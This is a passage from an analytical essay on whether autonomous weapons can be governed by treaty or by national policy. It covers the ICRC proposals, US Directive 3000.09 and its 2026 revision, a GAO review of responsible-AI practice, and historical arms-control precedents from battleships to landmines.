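Critics can object that states would sign a promise of meaningful control and then interpret it however they liked. The ICRC's proposal also has flexible terms. Paul Scharre, who called it nuanced, told Defense One (2021) that if states took it up, they would probably argue over what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon and what kinds of human-machine interaction the rules require.

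Vague terms are common in law. Sauer points out that the laws of war define civilians only by what they are not, and that no general formula can determine whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. Lawyers have to judge this case by case. He is defending another contested concept, human dignity, but the point applies equally well to meaningful control.

The ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention, predictability and operating limits. The comparison is limited because weapons, unlike industrial robots, face adversaries who try to jam or deceive them. Still, these standards show that human control can be specified in more detail than the word "meaningful" suggests.

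Sauer proposes to develop such detail in three steps. States would first agree on common language for a duty of human control. They would then study particular weapons in particular situations, as he does with the frigate and the tank. Finally, they would set minimum standards for design, such as how a control screen presents information, and rules for use that vary with the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission.

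The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that requires only "meaningful human control", but weaker against the ICRC's list. A treaty can limit the number of hours, square kilometres or attacks, and specify which targets are allowed. But states have not agreed on those numbers, and the duty to supervise "to the maximum extent feasible" leaves a lot to the judgment of the army that has to obey it.

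### Would states keep the promise?

Even a precise duty may be harder to keep than to sign. A government can destroy its stock of a banned weapon in peacetime, but its army has to obey a rule on human control in every attack, including when it is losing or the enemy is jamming its radios. In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than a person can react. But Sauer reports that Work added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate and would then have to decide how best to compete.

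Supporters can reply that armies mostly follow the ICRC's proposed restrictions already, so a treaty would turn existing practice into law. Armies use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, usually with a supervisor. But this practice is weaker evidence of future restraint than it seems, because armies have given up little by following it. The ICRC reports growing interest in swarms, in loitering munitions for offensive use, and in a wider range of targets and situations. As that interest grows, the rule would become more important, but armies would also have to give up more to follow it.

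The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon. It says states have fully complied with the bans on blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets partly because nobody had deployed these weapons. But anti-personnel mines still exist because some military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. By the same reasoning, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a better chance of working than a duty to supervise weapons that armies already rely on, provided that states agree to the ban soon.

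The ICRC's wording would also ban states from developing a weapon designed to select and attack people by itself, even if they promised never to use it that way. DODAAM could still sell the Super aEgis II for use against people with its human-in-the-loop mode, but it would have to remove the other two modes. This restriction would be easier to enforce on a company that advertises its products to foreign buyers than on an army that can secretly restore the software later.

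## The view that existing law is enough and no human need be in the loop

The United States and Russia argue that autonomous weapons don't need their own treaty because the laws of war already apply to every weapon, including future ones. A commander may not attack civilians with either a rifle or an autonomous drone, and must call off an attack that would do them excessive harm. These rules concern whom an attack hits and what the attacker could have foreseen. None of them requires a person to approve each target, so on this view an army may take people out of the loop whenever it can still obey the law without them.

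### Where the American and Russian arguments differ

The United States made the humanitarian case to the CCW's experts in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It argued that munitions can disable themselves if they find no target, software can alert commanders to civilians they would have missed, and a robot can hold its fire where a threatened crew would have to shoot at once. In a second paper that year, on human-machine interaction, the United States argued that the goal should be for machines to help "effectuate the intention of commanders", rather than human control itself. For example, a soldier has more control over a rifle than over a homing missile, but the missile may be more likely to hit only what he intended.

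In a 2019 working paper, *Potential Opportunities and Limitations of Military Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Russia also said it expects autonomous weapons to make fewer errors than human operators, whose mental state and moral or religious views can affect how they fight. Russia accepts that people should keep control over machines, but insists that each state decide how.

The two governments also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Russia's papers define autonomous weapons as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that operate without any operator involvement. This definition appears to exclude the Harpy, which is a munition, and every weapon that has a human supervisor. The American definition includes both. Russia can therefore argue that autonomous weapons do not exist yet and that a treaty would be premature. The United States already has the Phalanx on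 its ships, so it has to defend autonomous weapons as lawful and useful.

### Would machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the fullest version of the humanitarian argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He starts from how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect.

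Arkin thinks a robot could do better because it has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and does not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against rules taken from the laws of war and block it unless the rules allowed it.

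The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the law, but it does not show that robots would break it less. The governor can only apply its rules to the sensor data. If the sensors misidentify a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, the governor may approve the attack, even though a machine feels no malice. Arkin does not claim that the technology is ready. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet his standard, so his position differs from that of the governments that use his argument.

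In 2013, Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the laws of war and former US Air Force lawyer, replied to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*. He argued that it confuses weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful in a desert or on the open sea, where an army can know that no civilians are present. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to such places in advance, while Schmitt would leave the commander to apply the general law to each situation.

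In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect autonomy to arrive in small steps, as armies automate one function after another to keep up with faster enemies. There may therefore be no single moment when a new kind of weapon appears and states can ban it. They also argue that the states most likely to obey a ban would be those most likely to use the weapons carefully, and that if the weapons would have spared civilians, an early ban would mean more civilian deaths. They still want the United States to develop internal standards, be less secretive about them than usual, and persuade other countries to adopt them.

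The claim that a ban would lead to more deaths depends on what the autonomous weapon replaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 3. A ban would then lead to 2 more wrongful attacks per 100. But if the weapon is so cheap that the army attacks twice as often, it wrongly hits civilians in 6 of 200 attacks, compared with 5 of 100 for the soldiers. An army could also give the weapon's sensors to a soldier who still makes the final decision. The humanitarian argument supports removing the soldier only if the weapon does better alone than a soldier using its sensors.

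### What Directive 3000.09 requires

If states are to rely on existing law and internal standards, the American standards are the obvious ones to examine, because they are public and detailed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated copy of the new directive, describes it as the first major update of the policy. Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 version.

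Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sorts weapons as follows:

- An **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is a subtype whose design lets an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
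- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive sets the same limit on what counts as a "specific group" as the CCW's Chair did in 2026, so the set of all tanks of a certain model does not count as one.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must check, among other things, that the weapon has passed a legal review and that its makers have planned or carried out realistic tests. A weapon with both autonomous and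 semi-autonomous modes also needs approval, so an American version of the Super aEgis II could not avoid review just because its buyers kept a person in the loop.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects such as incoming missiles, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number;
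- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

If the drone above the road can attack only trucks that an operator selects, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it can select the trucks itself, senior officials must approve it, whether or not an operator watches. Once approved, it may operate with or without supervision. An operator's supervision doesn't exempt the drone from review, as it does the Phalanx, because the drone is hunting trucks rather than defending anything.

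The directive does not require a human in the loop, or even on it, and sets no minimum level of human involvement in an attack. It requires that people be able to exercise judgment, which a commander can do before launch by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target. The weapon must then finish its attacks within limits that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from an operator. The directive does not forbid weapons that select people as targets, which the ICRC would ban. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

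Critics have focused on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive's new version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left the term unexplained. The American paper on human-machine interaction defended the vagueness, arguing that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. Sauer also wants the standard to vary by weapon, but he wants states to agree on the minimum for each case, whereas the directive leaves that decision to the department that wants the weapon.

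The directive also binds only that department. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out, the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. It also does not cover mines.

### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives AI's fast progress as the reason for the annual reviews. The clause that orders the update calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but does not mention human judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. In October, Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, still described "appropriate levels of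 human judgment" as the department's term, which is a small sign of continuity.

The meaning of "autonomous weapons" was already in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) recommended updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than overhauling them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The Pentagon's public statements show how loosely people use these terms. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes an official who said in June that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Yet under Directive 3000.09, the Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously. The statement can be true only if the official did not count the Phalanx as AI, or counted switching it on as the critical decision. In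 the second case, "in the loop" would include what most people call "on the loop".

The category of semi-autonomous weapons has a similar problem. It includes missiles that find their target only after launch, provided the crew follows procedures that make the seeker likely to detect only what an operator has selected. Whether such a missile counts as autonomous therefore depends on how its crew uses it, which makes sense as law but is hard for an outsider to check.

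American doctrine is moving away from keeping a human in the loop. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. According to NDTV, the principles describe an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and say the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

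Supporters of non-binding standards say that such standards can keep up with technology, and these events support that claim. A president can order a rewrite in 90 days, while states have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. But a government can loosen a standard just as quickly when it becomes inconvenient, without asking any other country. A rival that wants to know how American weapons will behave in five years learns little from a directive that may change every year.

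### The Government Accountability Office's survey

Internal rules also work only if somebody applies them. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon carries out its own principles for responsible AI. It asked ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

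- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, as the tenets encourage.

Teams are supposed to look for risks, so the first figure is not bad news in itself. The other two are more worrying, although most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

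The offices meant to help were struggling. The Pentagon had filled three of ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI Division by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

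Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that same strategy. The senior officials have to check this before they approve a weapon, so part of the standard they apply is unfinished.

The survey is still weak evidence about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so the ten surveyed are at most about 3 per cent of them. The GAO selected the ten, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes ten parts of the department each answering for its own work. Not all of the projects are weapons. The reported questions concern the tenets, and do not show whether any official improperly approved an autonomous weapon. The GAO found that the Pentagon can adopt principles and then fail to staff the office that promotes them. Hegseth had already said in January that the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts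 of imperfect alignment".

### Anthropic and the question of who sets the rule

Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive's. According to NDTV, the company fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 because it insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons". Like Arkin's support for a moratorium, this objection applies to present machines and leaves open whether better ones would be acceptable.

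The Pentagon said a human already made every critical decision, so the dispute seems to have been more about whether a supplier could restrict what the armed forces did later than about what they were doing at the time.

NSPM-11 supported the government's position. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Gokmen (2026) reported in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* that agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on.

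There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that could switch off a weapon during a war would endanger the soldiers using it, and voters cannot remove its executives. But the episode also shows how few checks apply to a rule that exists only as policy. Anthropic's limit could last only as long as the government wanted its products on those terms, and the executive branch can remove the directive's limits itself. Congress could set firmer limits by statute, and Military Times reported that Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, has called for it to do so.

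### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has also tried to spread its approach abroad. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague, and that November it released a revised text with the first states to endorse it. Those states agree to use military AI in line with international law, check whether new weapons are lawful, test them, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications. They also commit to being able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

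Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. Like the directive, the declaration does not require a person to approve or supervise attacks, and it bans no weapon. The February version included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version omits it.

The declaration went from launch to agreed text in nine months, which supports Anderson and Waxman's belief that standards can spread without a treaty. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States and many of its allies, but not Russia or China. It creates no inspections or penalties, so its effect depends on whether governments carry it out at home. It has no expiry date, but it is uncertain how much weight the Trump administration gives it. NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security but did not withdraw the United States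 from the declaration, which is a separate commitment.

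## How well conventional arms have been controlled

States have a mixed record of controlling conventional arms. Five navies more or less kept to agreed limits on battleships for fourteen years, and no army is known to have fielded a laser designed to blind soldiers. But rules meant to protect merchant ships from submarines and cities from bombers collapsed in wartime, and five European countries have recently left the ban on anti-personnel mines. People who think autonomous weapons are harder to control than conventional arms assume that states have controlled conventional arms fairly well. Given the mixed record, an autonomous weapon could be very hard to control and still be no harder to control than some conventional weapons.

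### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre explain the successes and failures in terms of desirability (whether states want a limit) and feasibility (whether states could keep to it).

How desirable it is to control a weapon depends on how its military value compares with how horrible it seems. It can seem horrible because it causes needlessly cruel wounds, because armies cannot use it without hitting civilians, or because it could provoke an arms race or a first strike. Rulers have also objected to weapons that threatened their own position. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, which let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, but armies adopted it anyway. Military value usually counts for more than horror. Most states have renounced poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which cause far more suffering.

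The feasibility of arms control depends on four things. Each side must know exactly what the rule forbids. Its armed forces must be able to obey the rule in battle without breaking it by accident. It also needs some way to see whether the others comply, though its own spies and satellites may be enough. Finally, arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree.

Being able to see violations matters because states mostly comply for fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier report by the same pair for the think tank CNAS, points out that states have kept to the informal Australia Group's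 limits on exporting technology for chemical and biological weapons, but broke binding rules on gas in the First World War. If this is right, the CCW's long dispute over whether new rules should be binding may matter less than whether anyone could see a violation.

The two tests are easier to apply to the past than to the future. No scale exists for horror or military value, and after a ban fails, people can easily assume that the weapon must have been too useful to give up. The tests are more useful as a list of factors to compare than for predicting which treaties will last.

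### Counting battleships and tanks

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships to avoid an expensive building race. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the size of individual ships and their guns. For every 5 tons of battleship Britain or the United States could have, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships they had built or begun.

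The treaty did not provide for inspections. CNAS suggests the signatories may have expected to observe the construction of large warships themselves. Observation was a better check on the number of ships than on their weight. Japan built some cruisers heavier than it declared, but an extra battleship would have been much harder to hide.

The treaty also shifted the competition to other ships. It did not cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so navies built more cruisers. A 1927 conference failed to close this gap, and the 1930 London treaty closed part of it. Japan had long resented its smaller share and refused to renew the limits, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

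The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe applied a similar method to land and air forces between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty added inspections because tanks are easier to move and hide than battleships. Each country gave the others a yearly list of its equipment and where it was, and had to accept a quota of inspections at short notice. But escorts could keep inspectors out of a building if none of its doors was more than 2 metres wide, because a tank could not fit through them.

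The members destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment under this treaty. The Soviet Union avoided having to destroy some of its equipment by moving tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals before it signed, but the other side knew about this. The treaty ended for political reasons. Russia no longer wanted the limits, although inspectors could still count tanks. It suspended its participation in 2007, probably in response to American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. It withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

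Battleships and tanks both had high military value, which would have counted against these treaties on the desirability test. It helped that states only had to cap their numbers and could keep most of what they considered essential. Both treaties also applied in peacetime. CNAS thinks complicated rules are easier to keep then, because no army is under pressure to break them to win a battle.

### Rules for submarines and bombers

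Rules on how armed forces use a weapon in wartime have done much worse. Before the First World War, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after giving a warning and making sure the crew was safe. States had developed this rule for surface ships. In 1899 Russia proposed banning submarines, but other governments disagreed, and many delegates expected submarines to do little more than defend coasts. The rule therefore applied to submarines too.

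A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for rescued sailors. German submarines still mostly followed the rule at first. They fired a warning shot, searched the ship and let the crew leave before sinking it. But Britain had armed some of its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on or ram approaching submarines. In February 1915 Germany declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. It held back at times after American protests, then dropped all restrictions in January 1917.

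Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rule without solving the problem. When the Second World War began, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey it, but Germany started making exceptions within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The 1907 ban on attacking undefended towns also rested on a wrong assumption about technology, because states did not foresee that air defences would often fail to stop bombers. Germany could therefore claim in 1939 that Warsaw was a lawful target because it had defences, although these did little to protect it. Germany and Britain at first showed more restraint towards each other's cities, mainly because each feared reprisals. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, Hitler launched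 the Blitz, and both sides abandoned their restraint.

Yet the same two countries both had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies or cities. One reason is that they expected little advantage from it. The rule on gas was also simpler, since an army either used gas or did not, whereas bombing was legal against some targets and illegal against others a few streets away. Governments could also keep gas locked in depots, while bomber crews were flying every night and making mistakes.

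This evidence suggests that proposals to allow autonomous weapons in some circumstances and forbid them in others are less likely to work. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks more promising than its proposed limits on where, for how long and how often other autonomous weapons may attack. An army could obey those limits in peacetime exercises and still stretch them in war, as navies did with the rules on submarines. It could also break them by accident if software mistook a civilian lorry for a military one.

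### Blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for a rule about something an inspector cannot see. The CCW protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so whether a laser is legal depends on its intended use. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A limit on power or wavelength might have outlawed some of these lasers while failing to cover blinding lasers invented later. Lamberth and Scharre see the focus on intended use as a way to avoid having to predict how a technology will develop.

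The ban on blinding lasers has worked so far without any inspections. But CNAS points out that armies give up little by complying, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and can put a soldier out of action in much the same way.

Large-scale violations of the ban on blinding lasers would also be hard to hide, because the other side's hospitals would soon be treating many soldiers with the same eye damage. A drone strike leaves no such evidence of whether a person approved it. The ban is therefore good evidence that states can agree on a rule about a weapon's purpose, but weaker evidence that they would obey such a rule when the weapon is useful and a violation leaves no trace.

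### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines are conventional arms, but the ICRC and others also treat them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, a Brookings essay by the security analyst Zachary Kallenborn, gives the example of a Confederate landmine from the American Civil War that exploded when Union soldiers stepped on it. The sensitivity of such a weapon's sensor determines whether a child's hand can set it off or only a tank.

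States first tried to regulate how armies used mines. A 1980 CCW protocol required them to keep mines away from towns unless there was a military target nearby or they marked the minefield. Many armies ignored the protocol, and by the mid-1990s an estimated 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. When the CCW's members met to revise the protocol in 1995, only 14 supported a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 states signed a treaty in 1997 that banned using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines.

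The treaty relies on its members to report how many mines they have destroyed, rather than on regular inspections. Members have destroyed more than 55 million. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

The mine ban covers mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, but not mines designed for vehicles. It even lets armies fit an anti-vehicle mine with a device that kills anyone who tampers with it. The Brookings essay suggests a similarly narrow treaty for autonomous weapons, covering only those that use machine learning to attack people. Armies could then keep the weapons they most fear giving up, such as guns that shoot down missiles. But the comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can take a mine apart and measure how much weight sets it off, while a drone that attacks trucks may need only new software to attack people.

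The 2008 ban on cluster munitions has even more exceptions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States and Britain reportedly dropped about 380,000 of these small bombs. At the expected failure rate of 5 per cent, 19,000 would have remained unexploded on the ground.

The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, is "designed to detect and engage a single target object", and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Australia wanted an exemption so it could keep an artillery shell whose submunitions use sensors to search for vehicles. So one of the most recent bans on a conventional weapon exempts some munitions partly because they find their own targets.

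Both bans have lost members since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also gave notice that year that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot leave until the war is over.

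About 160 countries remain in the mine ban and more than 100 in the cluster munitions treaty, so neither has collapsed. But a country may later decide that it needs a weapon it gave up. Finland joined the mine ban in 2012, destroyed about a million mines and left in 2026. It has to make or buy new mines before it can lay any, which gives its neighbours some warning. A country that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could give less warning, because it might only have to switch an autonomous mode back on.

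### Small arms and the Arms Trade Treaty

Small arms are already widespread. The world has roughly a billion firearms, most of them owned by civilians, and a rifle can last for decades. No global treaty limits how many rifles an army may own.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates international sales of conventional arms, from pistols to warships. A government may not approve a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. In other cases it must assess the danger of serious violations and refuse if there is an "overriding risk", which the treaty does not define. Governments make these judgements themselves. They must also report on their own trade, but many do not. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not signed. The United States signed in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

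It is hard to say how well the treaty works, because nobody knows which sales governments would have approved without it. Two exporters can also disagree about a buyer without either clearly breaking the rules.

Autonomous weapons could spread almost as widely. According to the Brookings essay, simple ones are easy enough to build as a classroom project. An export treaty could stop the sale of a gun turret like the Super aEgis II to a particular government, but it would do little to stop people from copying software and installing it on a commercial drone.

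### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with a rule requiring human control of autonomous weapons. The grades are rough judgements, and "visibility" means how easily other countries can see a violation.

| Weapon and rule | Visibility | Military value | Holders | Clarity of rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships: caps, 1922 | High | High | Five main navies | High | Mostly held until 1936 |
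| Tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe: caps, 1990 | High, with inspections | High | 22 original signatories | High | Deep cuts, then collapse |
| Submarines: duty to warn merchant ships | High | High | Major navies | Fairly high | Failed in both world wars |
| Bombers: ban on attacking undefended towns, 1907 | High | High | Major powers | Low | Failed |
| Blinding lasers: ban, 1995 | High if widely used | Low | No known army | Fairly high | Has held |
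| Anti-personnel mines: ban, 1997 | Moderate | Moderate, but higher on a hostile border | Many armies | High | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five members left |
| Cluster munitions: ban, 2008 | High after use | Moderate | Dozens of armies | High, with exemptions | Most members remain; one left |
| Small arms: export rules, 2013 | Low | High | Every state and many civilians | Low | Uncertain |
| Autonomous weapons: human control | Low | High for missile defence, disputed for other uses | At least 89 states with automatic air defences | Low so far | No treaty |

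Being able to see violations clearly isn't enough to make a rule hold. The rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning failed even though everyone could see the sinkings. A weapon's military value explains more of the outcomes, but not all of them, since states limited battleships and tanks for years despite their value.

The table also makes bans look more effective than they are. CNAS acknowledges that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. Obeying a ban on a weapon an army never wanted is weak evidence that it would obey a ban on one it needs. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose earlier comparisons CNAS builds on, both consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important influence on whether arms control succeeds. The table probably also omits many potential failures, because governments seldom spend years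 negotiating over a weapon that they know their rivals will keep.

Some useful weapons, however, have stayed mostly off the battlefield. Most states refuse to use gas, even though the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Armies also generally avoid expanding bullets, which states banned in 1899, although police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to hit someone behind him. Armies had other ways to achieve what gas and expanding bullets do, but there was no good substitute for tanks or battleships, and states agreed only to cap those.

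When states have limited conventional weapons they valued, they have done so by counting the weapons in peacetime. This method is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a software setting can't be counted. The total bans that held best were on weapons that armies could do without. A ban on machines that target people could also succeed if armies decide they don't need such machines.

### What autonomous weapons share with conventional arms

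Most of the difficulties with controlling autonomous weapons also arise with conventional arms. States found submarines too useful to give up, small arms are too widely held to control, and the ban on cluster munitions needed lengthy exceptions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fail for any of these reasons even if everyone could inspect the software.

States have also limited weapons whose key features were hidden. Nobody can tell from a distance whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. Lamberth and Scharre suggest treating small drones the same way. If states feared swarms of drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones instead of trying to check which ones were autonomous. This would be much easier to verify, but armies would also lose operator-controlled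 drones, which a rule on human control is supposed to allow.

Countries have also always been able to abandon rules on the use of weapons overnight, because those rules depend on orders that a government can reverse. In December 1941, American submarines began sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning because their orders had changed, not the submarines themselves. Software adds to this problem because one update can change every weapon of a type.

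Autonomous weapons pose a new difficulty because the forbidden feature is hidden and quick to change, and a violation may stay hidden even after an attack. When Germany stopped warning merchant ships in 1915, survivors could report it and Britain could respond. An army under attack by drones may be unable to tell whether the enemy's operators still approve its strikes. It therefore cannot reliably retaliate for violations, and it may retaliate for one that never happened. States obey wartime rules mainly because they fear retaliation, so this uncertainty removes much of their reason to comply.

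Autonomous weapons are harder to control than battleships or tanks, because states could count the ships and tanks that treaties limited. The record does not show that they are harder to control in every respect than submarines, bombers or small arms, which states have controlled badly or hardly at all. The extra difficulty is greatest for a rule that a person must approve each attack, and much smaller for a ban on a visible type of drone.

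## Whether anyone can check that a human decided

Someone who wants to verify human control over a weapon could try to establish any of three facts: that the weapon cannot attack without a person, that its owner has not set it to attack without one, or that a person chose the target in a particular attack. The Super aEgis II gun turret, for example, can fire by itself. Its owner may have set it to wait for a password and a command, but can change that setting later. Changing it would not affect whether a person ordered a shot the turret had already fired.

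Many arms control agreements include no such checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that they provide no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate. States could therefore agree on a rule about human control without sending inspectors. But if armies obey wartime rules mainly because they fear retaliation, each side still needs a way to find out whether the other is obeying.

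### Why inspecting the weapon in advance fails

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how measuring neutrons from the warheads solved the problem. They know of no comparable method for AI. Methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

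Without a measurement of this kind, an inspector could test the weapon or read its code. A test can show that a weapon attacks by itself, but not that it never will. If the weapon's autonomous mode starts only when someone enters a secret 64-bit number, an inspector trying a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

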